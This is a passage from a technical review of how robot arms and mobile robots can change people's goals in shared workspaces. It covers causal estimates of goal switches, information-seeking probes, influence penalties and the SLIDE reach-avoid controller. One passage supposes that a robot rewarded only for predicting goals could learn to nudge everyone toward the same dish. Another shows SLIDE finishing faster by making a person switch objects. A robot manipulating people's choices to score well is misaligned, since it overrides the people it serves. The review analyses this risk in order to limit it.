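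Motion could prevent a switch if, for example, the arm passes over B just as the person begins to consider it. Suppose the motion stops five of the ten people who would have switched without it. The other five still switch, so the motion must have caused 25 of the 30 switches, or 83%. If it stops all ten, it caused all 30. So unless we assume that motion never prevents a switch, two thirds is the minimum share, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

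Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, get a different answer by treating people's responses as truly random. If no hidden factor makes some people or moments more prone to switching, then a person's switch beside the moving arm is no evidence about what that person would have done beside a still one. They would still have had a 90% chance of keeping their goal, so the probability of necessity is 0.9. Under this assumption, motion also prevents some switches, since 7% of people (0.1 × 0.7) would switch beside the still arm but not beside the moving one.

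The same counts can therefore support an answer of 67% or 90%, depending on why people switch. Hidden differences between people probably matter. In *Movement Improves the Quality of Temporal Perception and Decision-Making*, people judged a time interval by reaching for one of two targets, and some changed target mid-reach more often than others. Observing the same people repeatedly beside a still robot arm would show how large such differences are, but not whether someone was unusually indecisive on one occasion.

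For some purposes, the minimum is enough. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm, because the exposure then more likely than not caused the harm. Here the arm triples the rate of switching, so if a worker switches tasks beside the moving arm and burns their hand on a hot press, the motion probably caused the switch. If the rates were 20% and 30%, the minimum would be only a third, and the figures alone couldn't show whether the motion probably caused the switch.

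### When the comparison misleads

The figures of 10% and 30% could also arise if the arm had no influence. Suppose people switch in 35% of reaches when the bench is busy and 5% when it is quiet, whatever the arm does. If the bench is busy during five out of six reaches with a moving arm, but only one out of six with a still arm, people will switch in 30% of reaches with the moving arm and 10% with the still one.

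Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, show how badly this can go wrong. They sent a simulated robot through a corridor 100 times. When the way looked congested, it sometimes flashed a light to ask pedestrians to move aside. It got through in time on 63% of trips with the light and 84% without it, so the light seemed to do harm. But suitcases blocked part of the corridor on 29% of the trips. They made the robot more likely to flash its light and also slowed it down, since luggage doesn't step aside. Once the researchers compared trips with luggage only with each other, and did the same for trips without it, the light turned out to help. (The simulated pedestrians always obeyed the light, so this is a lesson in statistics, not evidence about people.)

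This correction works only for recorded causes. Jiang and colleagues looked for robot actions that help predict how close people stand. They suggest trying methods better suited to finding causes, such as causal Bayesian networks.

Errors in detecting switches can also make the arm appear to influence people when it doesn't. Suppose 10% of people switch whether or not the arm moves, and the detector catches all of them. When the arm moves, some people take a detour to A, and two in nine of the people who kept their goal are wrongly counted as switching. The measured switching rate is then 10% with a still arm and 30% with a moving one. Recording which mug each person picks up avoids this problem, but misses anyone who switches to B and then back to A.

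### One switch and many

Even a perfect recording of a single switch can't show what caused it, because it can't show what the person would have done without the robot's motion. Details can help by placing the switch in a narrower group of trials. If people switch in 50% of trials when the arm passes within ten centimetres of their hand, the motion caused at least 80% of the switches in those trials. But this is a probability for the group and doesn't identify which people would have switched anyway.

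The timing of a switch doesn't prove that the robot caused it either, because people change their minds without any robot nearby. In *Movement Improves the Quality of Temporal Perception and Decision-Making*, one group of participants changed target mid-reach in 3.4% of trials. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates*, people changed their minds in 7.6% of test trials, although some changed only their interpretation of what they saw, not what they wanted. If workers switched in 3.4% of reaches, someone who makes 500 reaches a day would switch 17 times without any influence from a robot, and a robot arm that never stops would be moving during all 17 switches.

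Randomising the arm's motion, as suggested earlier for training data, works here too. If chance decides whether the arm moves once a hand is heading for A, busy periods, tired workers and awkward layouts will be about equally common in the cases where it moves and the cases where it doesn't, and nobody has to list them.

Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, ran a similar experiment, but with a robotic exoskeleton that pushed people's arms sideways. Sixteen people each made 720 reaches towards a wide target that offered a reward at either end, and the robot pushed in a randomly chosen third of the reaches. People switched ends most often when both offered the same reward. They were also more likely to switch when they were moving slowly or were close to the other end, and switching also depended on the strength of the push.

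This is good evidence that a robot can change where a moving hand ends up, and that people are still weighing their options after they start to move. It is weaker evidence about an arm that only passes nearby, because a push carries the hand closer to the other target, and the researchers had reminded people that they might need to change their minds to earn the most. The researchers also left four people who never switched out of the main analysis, which makes sense for studying how switches happen but would exaggerate how common they are.

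A randomised test needs about 62 reaches under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in goal switches from 10% to 30% of reaches. Estimating the share of switches caused by the motion takes far more reaches. With 100 under each condition, the 95% confidence interval around two thirds runs from about 36% to 83%. With 1,000, it runs from 59% to 73%. These figures treat every reach as independent, so a study with only a few people would need more. Even in a randomised test, the motion could prevent some switches, so two thirds would still be an estimate of the minimum share.

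### Actions meant to reveal a goal

A robot can act to elicit evidence of a person's goal instead of waiting for it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that steers people to "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. If someone making stew would put the kale in the pan with probability 0.9, and someone making salad would do so with probability 0.1, the total variation distance between their next actions is 0.8, and a single action reveals a lot. If both would fetch a spoon next, the distance is 0 and the robot learns nothing from that action.

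The robot adds up these differences over all pairs of goals to measure how informative a situation is. It then searches a tree of its own possible actions and the person's likely responses for a path that leads to an informative situation and advances the task. It takes the first action on the best path, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again.

In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps when none were wasted. With the new decision-point method, the robot and its simulated partner took 0.70 extra steps. They took 7.02 with a method that sought as much information as possible, 9.46 with an earlier version of the decision-point method that ignored past actions, and 11.0 with a method that inferred the goal without steering the person. In two demonstrations with a real robot, where a researcher played the partner, they took one and three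 extra steps with the new method and between seven and ten with the others.

The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The hider followed one of several secret routes but fled whenever it saw the seeker. The seeker showed itself to make the hider flee towards a decision point, then moved out of sight. When the hider no longer saw the seeker, it returned to its route and revealed where it was heading. In 30 real-world trials, with a researcher driving the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 timesteps on average. Searching at random took 39 timesteps longer, and simply chasing the hider took 24 longer.

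The chase shows that probing can distort the behaviour it is meant to reveal. A seeker that kept closing in repeatedly triggered the hider's escape manoeuvre, so it saw mostly reactions to itself and its estimate of the hider's route became inaccurate. The better method worked because the hider always returned to its original route, whereas a real person who has just been chased might well choose another hiding place. The study leaves goal changes during a task to future work.

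Some human evidence suggests that an interruption can change a person's goal as well as their path. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates*, people sometimes had to correct a movement because of new information about what they were looking at. Occasionally they also changed an earlier choice of colour, which was unrelated to the new information. No robot was involved, but a robot's probing action could plausibly have the same effect if it makes someone redirect their hand.

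The usual measures of success wouldn't detect a goal change. If the robot puts out a bowl to see what people do with the kale, and this prompts ten of 50 people making stew to make salad instead, the robot can still score perfectly by identifying every final goal correctly and wasting no steps.

A robot rewarded only for certainty about people's goals could do even better by nudging everyone towards salad, since a goal is easiest to predict when everyone has the same one. The planner in the 2026 study can't discover this strategy because it assumes that goals are fixed, but a robot that learned by trial and error might.

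Choosing probes that favour no particular goal should reduce the risk. Fetching a spoon is safer than putting out a bowl, and both cooking robots already prefer actions that suit many recipes. But an action can suit most recipes and still make one of them more tempting. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) warns that a planner with no model of how people respond to probes can choose exploratory actions that are too aggressive.

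Randomisation can also test whether the probes change people's goals. The robot could probe in a randomly chosen half of its meals and only help in the rest. If people finish with stew in 50% of the meals without probing and 40% of those with it, the probes changed the dish made by at least one person in ten. About 390 meals of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The comparison would miss the effect if equal numbers of people switched in each direction.

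## Planning motion that leaves the person's goal unchanged

A planner that can forecast how each motion would affect the person's goal can weigh that effect against the robot's own task. The simplest method gives every candidate motion a score,

score = task cost + λ × predicted influence,

and picks the motion with the lowest one. The task cost could be the time in seconds. The predicted influence comes from conditional predictions, and λ (lambda) is the delay, in seconds, that the robot should accept to prevent one certain goal change.

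Suppose a person is reaching for mug A, and the arm has to fetch a jug from behind it. The arm can go straight past A, take a detour, or wait until the person has the mug. With invented figures, the scores are:

| Motion | Time | Influence | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 2.0 s | 0.5 | **2.5** | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Detour | 2.6 s | 0.1 | 2.7 | **2.8** | 4.6 |
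| Waiting | 4.0 s | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.0** |

The direct path is best at λ = 1, the detour at λ = 2 and waiting at λ = 20. The detour takes 0.6 seconds longer than the direct path and reduces the influence by 0.4, so it is better than the direct path when λ is above 1.5. Waiting takes 1.4 seconds longer than the detour and removes only the remaining 0.1, so it is best only when λ is above 14.

Nobody has a good general method for setting λ. Sun and colleagues use a similar weight in their courteous car and say it is difficult to set. They learned a value from recordings of human drivers, but they point out that designers may not want a robot to copy how considerate people are. In a workspace, λ should probably also depend on how much harm would result if the person switched from one particular object to the other.

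### A penalty or a hard limit

A planner can instead rule out every motion whose predicted influence exceeds a limit and take the fastest one left. The arm takes the detour with a limit of 0.2 and waits with a limit of 0.05.

The two methods differ most when alternatives are slow. If clutter makes the detour take 10 seconds and waiting would take 12, a planner with λ = 2 sends the arm straight past A, because the direct path still scores 3.0. A limit of 0.2 on influence would prevent this. But a limit can also leave the robot with no permitted motion, and a planner that uses one treats influences of 0.19 and 0.01 as equally good.

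A planner that penalizes influence can never choose some reasonable compromises. Suppose the arm could also take a wider detour that lasts 3.5 seconds and has an influence of 0.05. This detour scores better than the first one only if λ is above 18, and better than waiting only if λ is below 10, so no value of λ selects it, whereas a limit of 0.05 on influence does.

Small influences also add up. An influence of 0.1 on each of 500 reaches a day could change about 50 goals, so a factory may need a daily limit on total influence as well as a limit for each motion.

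Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, put a limit on the robot's sacrifice instead. They object that a weighted courtesy term doesn't cap how much the robot gives up, so it may back away or never finish its task. Their "inconvenience budget" caps

(cost of the robot's plan − cost of its ideal plan) / cost of its ideal plan,

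and they set the cap at 0.2 in their main simulations. In the jug example, the detour is 30% slower than the ideal and waiting is 100% slower. A budget of 0.2 would therefore leave only the direct path, which has the largest influence on the person. A designer who wants both kinds of limit has to decide which one gives way when no motion satisfies both.

### A system that protects people's paths

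Peddi and Bezzo (2021), in *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments*, start from a hard limit on how far a mobile robot may push people off course. For every person nearby and at every moment t, they require

distance between the person's actual and intended positions at time t ≤ δ.

The robot can't observe the intended path, so the system never calculates this distance. It uses closeness as a substitute. In the simulated training data, people react when the robot comes within a set distance of them, and the system learns to predict this "interference" as follows:

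1. It describes the situation with eight numbers: the person's relative position (two numbers) and heading, the distance between them and how fast it is changing, both speeds, and the robot's lane, which is its sideways position.
2. It finds similar situations in its library and builds a decision tree from them. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in "interfering" or "not interfering". The tests along the way serve as an explanation.
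3. If the tree predicts interference, the system builds a second tree from situations where the person was moving similarly. This tree tests only the robot's speed and lane, the two things the robot can change.
4. Each branch of the second tree that ends in "not interfering" is a possible correction. The system prefers branches whose training examples mostly agree.

In one simulation, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s could avoid interference by slowing to 0.35–0.45 m/s or to below 0.25 m/s, and the system chose the slower range. A correction specifies what the robot should already have been doing, so the robot tries to match a "ghost" copy of itself that made the change immediately.

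Peddi and Bezzo call these corrections counterfactuals because they would reverse the tree's prediction. The corrections don't show what a particular person would have done. But the robot used to collect the training data ignored people, which avoids the error that a considerate operator can introduce.

Peddi and Bezzo report that the system eliminated interference 72% of the time in 50 simulated trials with ten people each. The failures happened in dense crowds, where the robot was dealing with seven or more people on average. The paper gives no figure for an uncorrected robot in the same crowds, so the improvement is unknown.

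The tests with real people were laboratory demonstrations with one or two people and a distance threshold of one metre. In the first demonstration, the robot changed lanes and stayed at least 2.09 metres away from the person. After the researchers removed much of the training data, the robot moved towards the person and came within 0.91 metres, and the person changed his path. Once the system added this encounter to its library, the robot kept 2.13 metres away. With two people, the smallest distance was 1.23 metres.

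The later paper *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) corrected robot motion in a broadly similar way. People rated the counterfactual robot trajectories as significantly more competent than the originals. However, the researchers had to replay the follower's original movements beside the new robot motion, so this study also can't show how a follower would have responded to it.

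### What protecting a goal would require

A limit on how far the person's path deviates can be too strict or too loose for protecting their goal. Someone who reaches around the arm to get mug A may exceed a 10 cm limit without changing goals. If mugs A and B are 40 cm apart, a 50 cm limit allows the person to switch to B. Distance from the arm is also an unreliable measure, because a person two metres away can see that the arm is heading for A and may switch to B.

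To protect a goal, the robot needs a list of possible goals, a belief about which one the person has, and a conditional prediction of whether they would keep it. It can then calculate

P(goal kept | motion) = Σ P(goal) × P(goal kept | goal, motion).

In the earlier example based on Pandya and colleagues' formula, the robot's belief that the person wants A is 0.9. If the arm goes for A, someone who wants A keeps that goal with probability 0.75, and someone who wants B keeps theirs with probability 0.95. If the arm goes for B, the two probabilities swap. Given the robot's belief, the person's overall chance of keeping their goal is therefore 0.77 if the arm goes for A and 0.93 if it goes for B.

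If the belief in A were 0.5, both choices would give 0.85, so the robot would have to wait for more evidence before its choice of mug could protect the person's goal.

Peddi and Bezzo's decision trees could predict goal changes too, but the training examples would need to be labeled by whether the person changed goals instead of whether the robot came too close. The trees would also need inputs for which object the arm is moving toward and how long it will block the others. Collecting enough examples would be slow, since people rarely change goals in most recordings.

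### Choosing an object the person is unlikely to want

When several objects would suit the robot equally well, it can avoid the one the person is likely to choose. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that does this without first committing to one guess about the person's goal. For each goal the person might have, the planner calculates the robot's cost of reaching the nearest object that doesn't conflict with that goal. It then averages these costs, weighting each by the estimated probability of that goal, and chooses the movement with the lowest average.

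For example, one step towards B might leave the arm 3 seconds from B and 5 from A, while a step straight ahead leaves it 3.7 seconds from either. If the estimated probability that the person wants A is 0.6, a step towards B leaves an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 seconds, so the arm moves straight ahead. At 0.7, the average falls to 3.6 seconds and the arm moves towards B.

The researchers tested this with 28 people and excluded two of them for not following instructions. Each person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them. The researchers compared this robot with two others. One stamped the boxes in a random order, and the other committed to a box once its prediction of the person's goal reached 50% confidence.

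| Robot | Trials with a collision | Time the robot took |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12 of 26 | 46.4 s |
| Predicts, then commits | 8 of 26 | 56.7 s |
| Keeps updating | 0 of 26 | 64.6 s |

People also stood idle for less time with the updating robot than with the random one (0.46 seconds versus 1.62). Their own completion times didn't differ significantly. Their ratings of the three robots didn't either, once the researchers accounted for collisions.

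These are good results from real people, but they concern collisions and waiting. Pellegrinelli and colleagues assume that people move independently of the robot, and they leave the robot's effect on people's choice of goal to future work. The diamond-collecting game described earlier provides more direct support, because people reported the fewest goal changes when the robot went for a goal they weren't heading for.

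The method protects the person's current goal better than their next one. If the arm takes B while the person is busy with A, the person can't choose B afterwards. This hardly matters with boxes that both the person and the arm have to visit, but it matters when the arm carries the object away.

### Counting what the person loses

The courtesy penalty that Sun and colleagues tested with different baselines is

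λ × max(0, person's cost with this motion − their cost in the baseline).

The robot gets no credit for making the person better off than the baseline.

This penalty can favour a goal change. Suppose again that A is worth 1 to the person and each second of waiting subtracts 0.1. If B is worth 0.7, switching loses them 0.3, so a courteous robot would make them wait two seconds rather than switch. If B is worth 0.95, switching loses them only 0.05, so the robot would make them switch rather than wait one second. This is sensible if the values are right and nothing else matters. But the robot has to know the values, and the person who keeps getting soup might object even if it is almost as good as the curry.

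In simulation, raising λ made the robot car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of a human driver. When the human drove slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. In another test, it backed up to block a third car so that the human could pass undisturbed. A robot that is courteous to one person can therefore strongly influence others unless its penalty includes them.

Sun and colleagues learned a model of driving from 100 lane changes by human drivers on a California motorway and tested it on another 53. A model with the courtesy term reproduced the drivers' paths more closely than one without it. This suggests that human drivers consider the inconvenience they cause, but the study didn't test how people respond to a courteous robot.

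### Preventing later conflicts

A robot can also spend time now to avoid getting in someone's way later. *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (Bansal, Newbury and colleagues, 2020) describes a person and a robot arm on opposite sides of a table, each collecting blocks of their own colour. The robot first took blocks it could reach without a conflict. When one of the person's blocks was in the way, the robot moved it closer to the person.

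In simulation, these supportive actions reduced the arm's safety stops from 7.3 to 2.4 per run in the harder of two layouts, and from 4.6 to 3.0 in the easier one. In a study with 16 participants, the robot also stopped significantly less often in the hard layout, and participants preferred the supportive robot there. But the robot's average completion time rose from 162.9 to 208.9 seconds (28%), and people didn't finish significantly faster.

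If the robot stops less often, its motionless arm should block objects less often. However, Bansal and colleagues didn't measure goal changes. Moving someone's block also changes which block is nearest, and so probably which one they take next, and it could interrupt someone who was about to pick that block up.

*Courteous Anticipation* (2026) applies the same idea to a series of tasks. Its planner minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected future cost for all the robots that share the space. The paper considers other robots, but the same calculation would work for people. Suppose an arm can place a jug in front of mug A in 1 second or to one side in 1.5, and there is a 60% chance that a jug in front will later delay someone by 2 seconds. The expected totals are then 2.2 seconds in front and 1.5 to the side. The planner needs only the probability that someone will want the mug,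 not that person's identity.

### Legible motion as a remedy

Legible motion helps people avoid conflicts with a robot, but its effect depends on what the motion reveals. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way. In different trials, the robot made its destination obvious, showed that it would pass on a fixed side, adapted that side to the person, or made no effort to be legible.

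Two adaptive versions of the robot scored 5.7 and 5.8 out of 9 for competence, against 5.1 for the robot with a fixed side and 4.6 for the one that showed its destination. People also changed speed most abruptly beside the robot that showed its destination. Everyone already knew it was heading for the far end of the hallway, so showing this didn't help them get past. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped people move smoothly when they were distracted.

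The participants always had to reach the other end, so the study provides little evidence about goal changes. But one adaptive robot estimated which side the person was likely to take and then clearly chose the other side, a rule that could work at a table.

Legible motion protects people's goals only if the robot has first chosen its own goal well, as the earlier mug example shows. If the arm swings out towards A, someone who wants A leaves it to the robot. If it swings towards B, their belief that the robot is going for A falls to 0.14, and A becomes an even safer choice for them, but someone who wanted B would give it up. If the robot's belief that the person wants A is 0.9, swinging towards B should change the goals of about one person in ten, and swinging towards A about nine in ten.

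### Rearranging the workspace

*Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Roncone and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that changes the workspace before the task begins. It moves objects apart and adds "virtual obstacles", which people see as barriers through an augmented-reality headset. The algorithm searches for layouts in which reaches for different objects look different from the start. A layout scores well if the correct goal soon becomes much more probable than the next most likely goal.

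The researchers tested the layouts with 20 people in an online cooking game without a robot, and with 12 people who sorted cubes alongside a robot arm. In the cube task, early predictions were significantly more accurate with the optimised layout than with the original. A model reached about 90% accuracy after training on half the available data.

Better predictions can help a robot keep out of the way. A layout can still affect which goal a person chooses, even though, as Tung and colleagues note, people remain free to choose any of them. For instance, the person who values B at 0.95 would take it if a barrier added 0.6 seconds to the reach for A. The algorithm's score covers every goal the person might have, so it doesn't reward changing the person's choice, but it doesn't penalize it either. The study measured how well the robot could predict people's choices, not whether the layout changed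 them.

A designer could limit how much a new layout changes the relative effort of reaching each object. Comparing how often people choose each object in the old and new layouts would show whether the limit works.

### Correcting a goal change afterwards

Any forecast can be wrong, so the robot may have to respond after a person has started to switch goals, often with very little time. Suppose the person's hand needs 1.2 seconds to reach B after turning away from A. If the robot needs three observations, 0.2 seconds apart, to recognise the switch, and its arm then needs 0.5 seconds to clear the way to A, the person has 0.1 seconds left to notice and turn back.

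Stopping works best before the arm reaches the space in front of A. Once the arm is there, stopping prolongs the obstruction. The arm in Bansal and colleagues' simulation had this problem because, after a safety stop, it stayed in place until the simulated person moved away.

Retreating clears the space, but it is too late if the person has already picked up B and no longer wants A. A retreat could also draw someone who had been happy to take B back to A, because people in the study by Jiang and colleagues tended to step forward when a robot began to back away.

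If the arm has taken the object, it can return the object. This helps the person who wanted mug A as long as they haven't poured their coffee into mug B. It doesn't help the worker who has already fastened the bracket with a weak bolt, unless someone replaces the bolt. Returning an object unasked can also be a second suggestion.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, show how much work a robot's wrong actions can create. They tested household robots with users simulated by a language model, who could accept, undo or redirect the robot's actions. They then compared how many actions the users took with and without a robot. With one earlier method, undoing the robot's actions took more work than the robot saved, and users took 160% more actions overall than they would have without it. Patel and Chernova's method saved users 17.7% of their actions overall, although they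 still had to correct 11.7%. It also learns from rejected actions and avoids repeating one for a while on the same day.

Waiting for the user to object can fail, though, because the user may adapt to what the robot did rather than undo or correct it. If the robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter, the simulated user may eat there instead of at the table, and the robot gets no sign that it may have changed their plan.

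The robot can find this out by asking, provided it asks while the person can still choose. Once someone has burnt their hand on the hot press, it is too late to ask whether they meant to clear the press. Frequent questions would also interrupt people.

*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that keeps its requests to a minimum by adapting to the person first. A person and a robot arm take turns placing and removing blocks on a grid, and neither knows the other's task. If the person starts building a diagonal, the robot looks for a way to finish its own task around it. It asks the person to move a block only when adapting isn't enough. The robot is then sure to complete its task only if the person eventually agrees to its requests, which is a reasonable limitation because it leaves them the choice.

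### Why waiting is not always neutral

In the jug example, waiting has no influence because the baseline is a still arm. If the baseline is instead a table with no robot, waiting has an influence of 0.1, because in the earlier figures the person's chance of taking A is 0.9 without a robot and 0.8 beside a still one. The detour then has an influence of 0.2 and the direct path 0.6. A penalty still selects the same motion because all three influences have risen by 0.1, but a hard limit of 0.05 now rules out all three motions, including waiting.

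The effect of waiting also depends on where the arm waits. At its usual resting place, it may do little more than crowd the table, but in front of A it blocks the mug.

A pause can also be hard to interpret. The person may think the arm is letting them go first, or that it has broken down. If they put down their mug to fetch the jug for the motionless robot, their goal has changed because the robot didn't move. No experiment described here measured this, but Geldenbott and Leung found a related effect on paths in simulations, where the person had to do most of the swerving when a cautious robot froze.

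The arm and the person can also get stuck waiting for each other. If the arm pauses near A until the person has taken it, and the person waits for the arm to finish, neither moves, and the person eventually gives up and takes B.

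## Deliberate influence and the limits placed on it

A standoff like this gives the simplest reason to let a robot change a person's goal on purpose. If the arm moves early and clearly towards mug A, the person can take B at once.

Influence can also save time when the arm and the person are both already heading for mug A. Suppose the arm would have to wait two seconds while the person takes the mug. If the arm goes first, the person switches to B, which takes them 0.3 seconds longer to reach. Together they save 1.7 seconds, and the arm never comes close to the person's hand. This is a good trade if the mugs are identical, but if the person has a reason to want A, the calculation leaves out what they lose by switching.

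People steer each other in this way too. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) gives the example of someone who grabs their favourite bottle first so that their partner has to take a different one. If the partner refuses to adapt or adapts too late, the two collide. The paper's controller, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), is meant to let a robot influence a person only when the robot can still back out safely.

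### A game between the arm and the person

SLIDE treats the encounter as a reach-avoid game. The robot must reach a target, here any object on the table, and stay out of the failure set, the states a safety controller must avoid. It must do both even if the human takes the worst action the model allows.

Two functions describe the robot's aims. In state x, l(x) is zero or less if the robot has reached the target, and g(x) is above zero if it has failed. The value of the state is

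V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over robot actions of max over human actions of V(next state) } }.

If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach the target without ever failing, whatever the person does within the model.

In an invented example, g is 5 cm minus the distance between the arm and the person's hand, and l is the gripper's distance from the nearest object minus 5 cm. The arm is 20 cm from the hand and 10 cm from mug A, so g = −15 and l = 5. If the arm reaches for A now, the person's worst response leads to a state with a value of 3, which means a collision. If the arm waits, their worst response leads to a value of −1. The arm chooses the lower of the two, so

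V = max{ −15, min{ 5, −1 } } = −1.

The arm can succeed, but only by waiting. It is preparing for someone who would lunge into its path, which real people rarely do.

SLIDE therefore limits the human actions in the game with a conditional prediction. A neural network predicts the person's actions over the next second from both sides' movement over the past second, the objects on the table and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It outputs several possible behaviours, each with a probability, and SLIDE drops those whose probability is below a threshold. For each remaining behaviour, SLIDE finds the smallest and largest actions that are reasonably likely and lets the simulated person do anything in between.

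Suppose the network predicts that if the arm reaches for A, the person will turn to B with probability 0.7, stop with probability 0.25 and carry on towards A with probability 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, SLIDE leaves out the moves that only someone carrying on towards A would make. The worst remaining response to an immediate reach might then lead to a value of −4 instead of 3, so the arm reaches for A immediately. The robot now relies on the person to give way. Pandya and colleagues call the underlying assumption, that the person's next action always lies within the limits the robot has inferred, the "inference hypothesis".

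The state also includes the robot's belief. In the experiments, 24 numbers describe the movement of the robot and the person, and 15 describe the current forecast. Because the network makes a new forecast at every step, the robot can plan around what it will soon learn. For example, it can start towards A and turn away if the person keeps coming.

A state with 39 dimensions is far too large for an exact solution, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. One network controlled the robot, a second controlled the simulated person and was trained to make the robot fail, and a third estimated V. If the second network's action fell outside the predicted limits, the program moved the action back inside them. Training took 61 hours, compared with 28 hours for a version with marginal predictions and five hours for a version without predictions.

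This process loses the formal guarantee because the network only approximates V. The forecasts used in training also assumed that the robot was heading for the object nearest to it, so they could describe the person's response to a motion the robot wasn't going to make.

### What the simulated trials found

The table held two mugs and two bottles. Two simulated arms, each with two joints, represented the robot and the person, and the robot's arm was stronger. The simulated person inferred the robot's goal with Bayes' rule and always wanted an object of a different type from the robot's goal. The person switched goals when the robot's most likely goal had a probability above 0.3 and was the same type of object as the person's own. The new goal was the object that seemed least likely to be the robot's. With four objects, 0.3 is only slightly above the 0.25 each would have if all were equally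 likely.

Pandya and colleagues ran each controller 1,000 times from random starting points, with a limit of 15 seconds:

| Controller | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Game against a worst-case person | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with marginal predictions | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
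| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24% faster than the version with marginal predictions, which was hardly faster than the worst-case controller. In these simulations, forecasting the person's behavior was of little use unless the forecast accounted for the robot's plan. SLIDE had four more collisions than the marginal version in 1,000 trials, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is from about 0.7 percentage points fewer collisions to 1.5 more.

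In one trial, the robot using SLIDE moved toward the blue bottle that the person was heading for, and after 1.2 seconds the person switched to the yellow mug. From the same starting point, the robot using marginal predictions waited for the person to move out of the way and then took the yellow mug. SLIDE finished sooner, but it did so by changing the person's goal.

The prediction results are more mixed. Of the 14,000 test points, 2,457 were at or next to time steps when the person changed goals. At these points, conditioning on the robot's plan reduced the error at the end of the one-second forecast by 25%, from 0.40 to 0.30. Both models had the same average error over the whole second, 0.007.

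Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE with simulated people unlike those in its training data. With stubborn people, who never changed goals, it collided in 1.8% of trials. In one trial with a stubborn person, the robot tried to make the person switch to the red bottle, then gave up after a few steps and took the blue one. With adversarial people, who always went for the goal the robot seemed to be pursuing, the collision rate rose to 3.8%. The inference hypothesis fails here because these people do the opposite of what is forecast.

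Much of SLIDE's speed may come from predicting when a person will stay out of the way, rather than from making people switch goals. SLIDE took 1.9 seconds with people it could influence and 2.0 seconds with stubborn people, who never switch. If its speed came mainly from making people switch, it should have been considerably slower with the stubborn group. SLIDE's predicted limits on human actions were also only about 7% narrower than those from marginal predictions when the person was changing goals, but about 43% narrower at other times.

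The paper doesn't report how long the other controllers took with stubborn people, or how often anyone changed goals, so the share of the 0.6-second gain that came from goal changes is unknown. If that share is small, a robot could keep most of the gain without influencing anyone's goal.

The simulated person is also a poor test of whether a switch is worthwhile. It was programmed to switch, and its only basis for preferring an object was that it differed from the robot's, so giving up a bottle was no loss. The table reports only the robot's times, so a robot that saved 0.6 seconds by delaying the person a full second would look just as good.

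### Counting a goal change as a failure

SLIDE's failure set contains only collisions, so the arm succeeds if it drives the person away from mug A and reaches the mug without touching them. In the preprint's abstract, Pandya and colleagues warned that influence can compromise the "safety" of people nearby. In the version published in 2025, they changed this to "physical safety", which more accurately describes what the method protects.

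A limit on goal changes could be added to the game through the failure function g. But if the robot failed whenever the person ended up with a different mug from the one they set out for, the simulated adversary could beat it at any time by switching mugs, even if the arm never moved. The robot would also fail if a real person switched after noticing a chip in mug A.

The rule needs a baseline. As an illustration, let W be the probability that the person will end up with A if the arm stays still from now on. For each step the arm takes, let

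D = | expected W after the step − W before the step |,

and let C be the sum of D over all the steps so far. The new failure function is

g_new = max{ g_collision, C − τ },

where τ is the most influence that the designers allow. The robot now fails if it hits the person or if C exceeds τ.

Suppose W starts at 0.8, τ is 0.2, and three steps towards A would lower W by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.11. After two steps C is 0.14, and the third would raise it to 0.25, so the arm has to stop or do something else. If the person now notices the chip and turns to B, W falls almost to zero, but C stays at 0.14 because the arm's step didn't cause the fall. An arm that stays still adds nothing to C, so the adversary can't make the arm fail just by switching goals.

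If the robot compared each step only with the situation at that moment and didn't add up the results, it could move someone from A to B through many small pushes, each within the limit. Adding up the results prevents this, because the total change in the person's probability of taking A can't be larger than the expected value of C.

The arm can't always stay still, though. If it has to pull back to avoid a collision, that movement may change the person's goal, so the designers would have to decide which limit to relax.

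C would add only one number to the planner's state, but estimating W is harder. SLIDE's network predicts only one second ahead, which is often too short to show which object a person will end up holding. The forecast would also have to be right about what the arm causes, not just about which motions tend to occur together.

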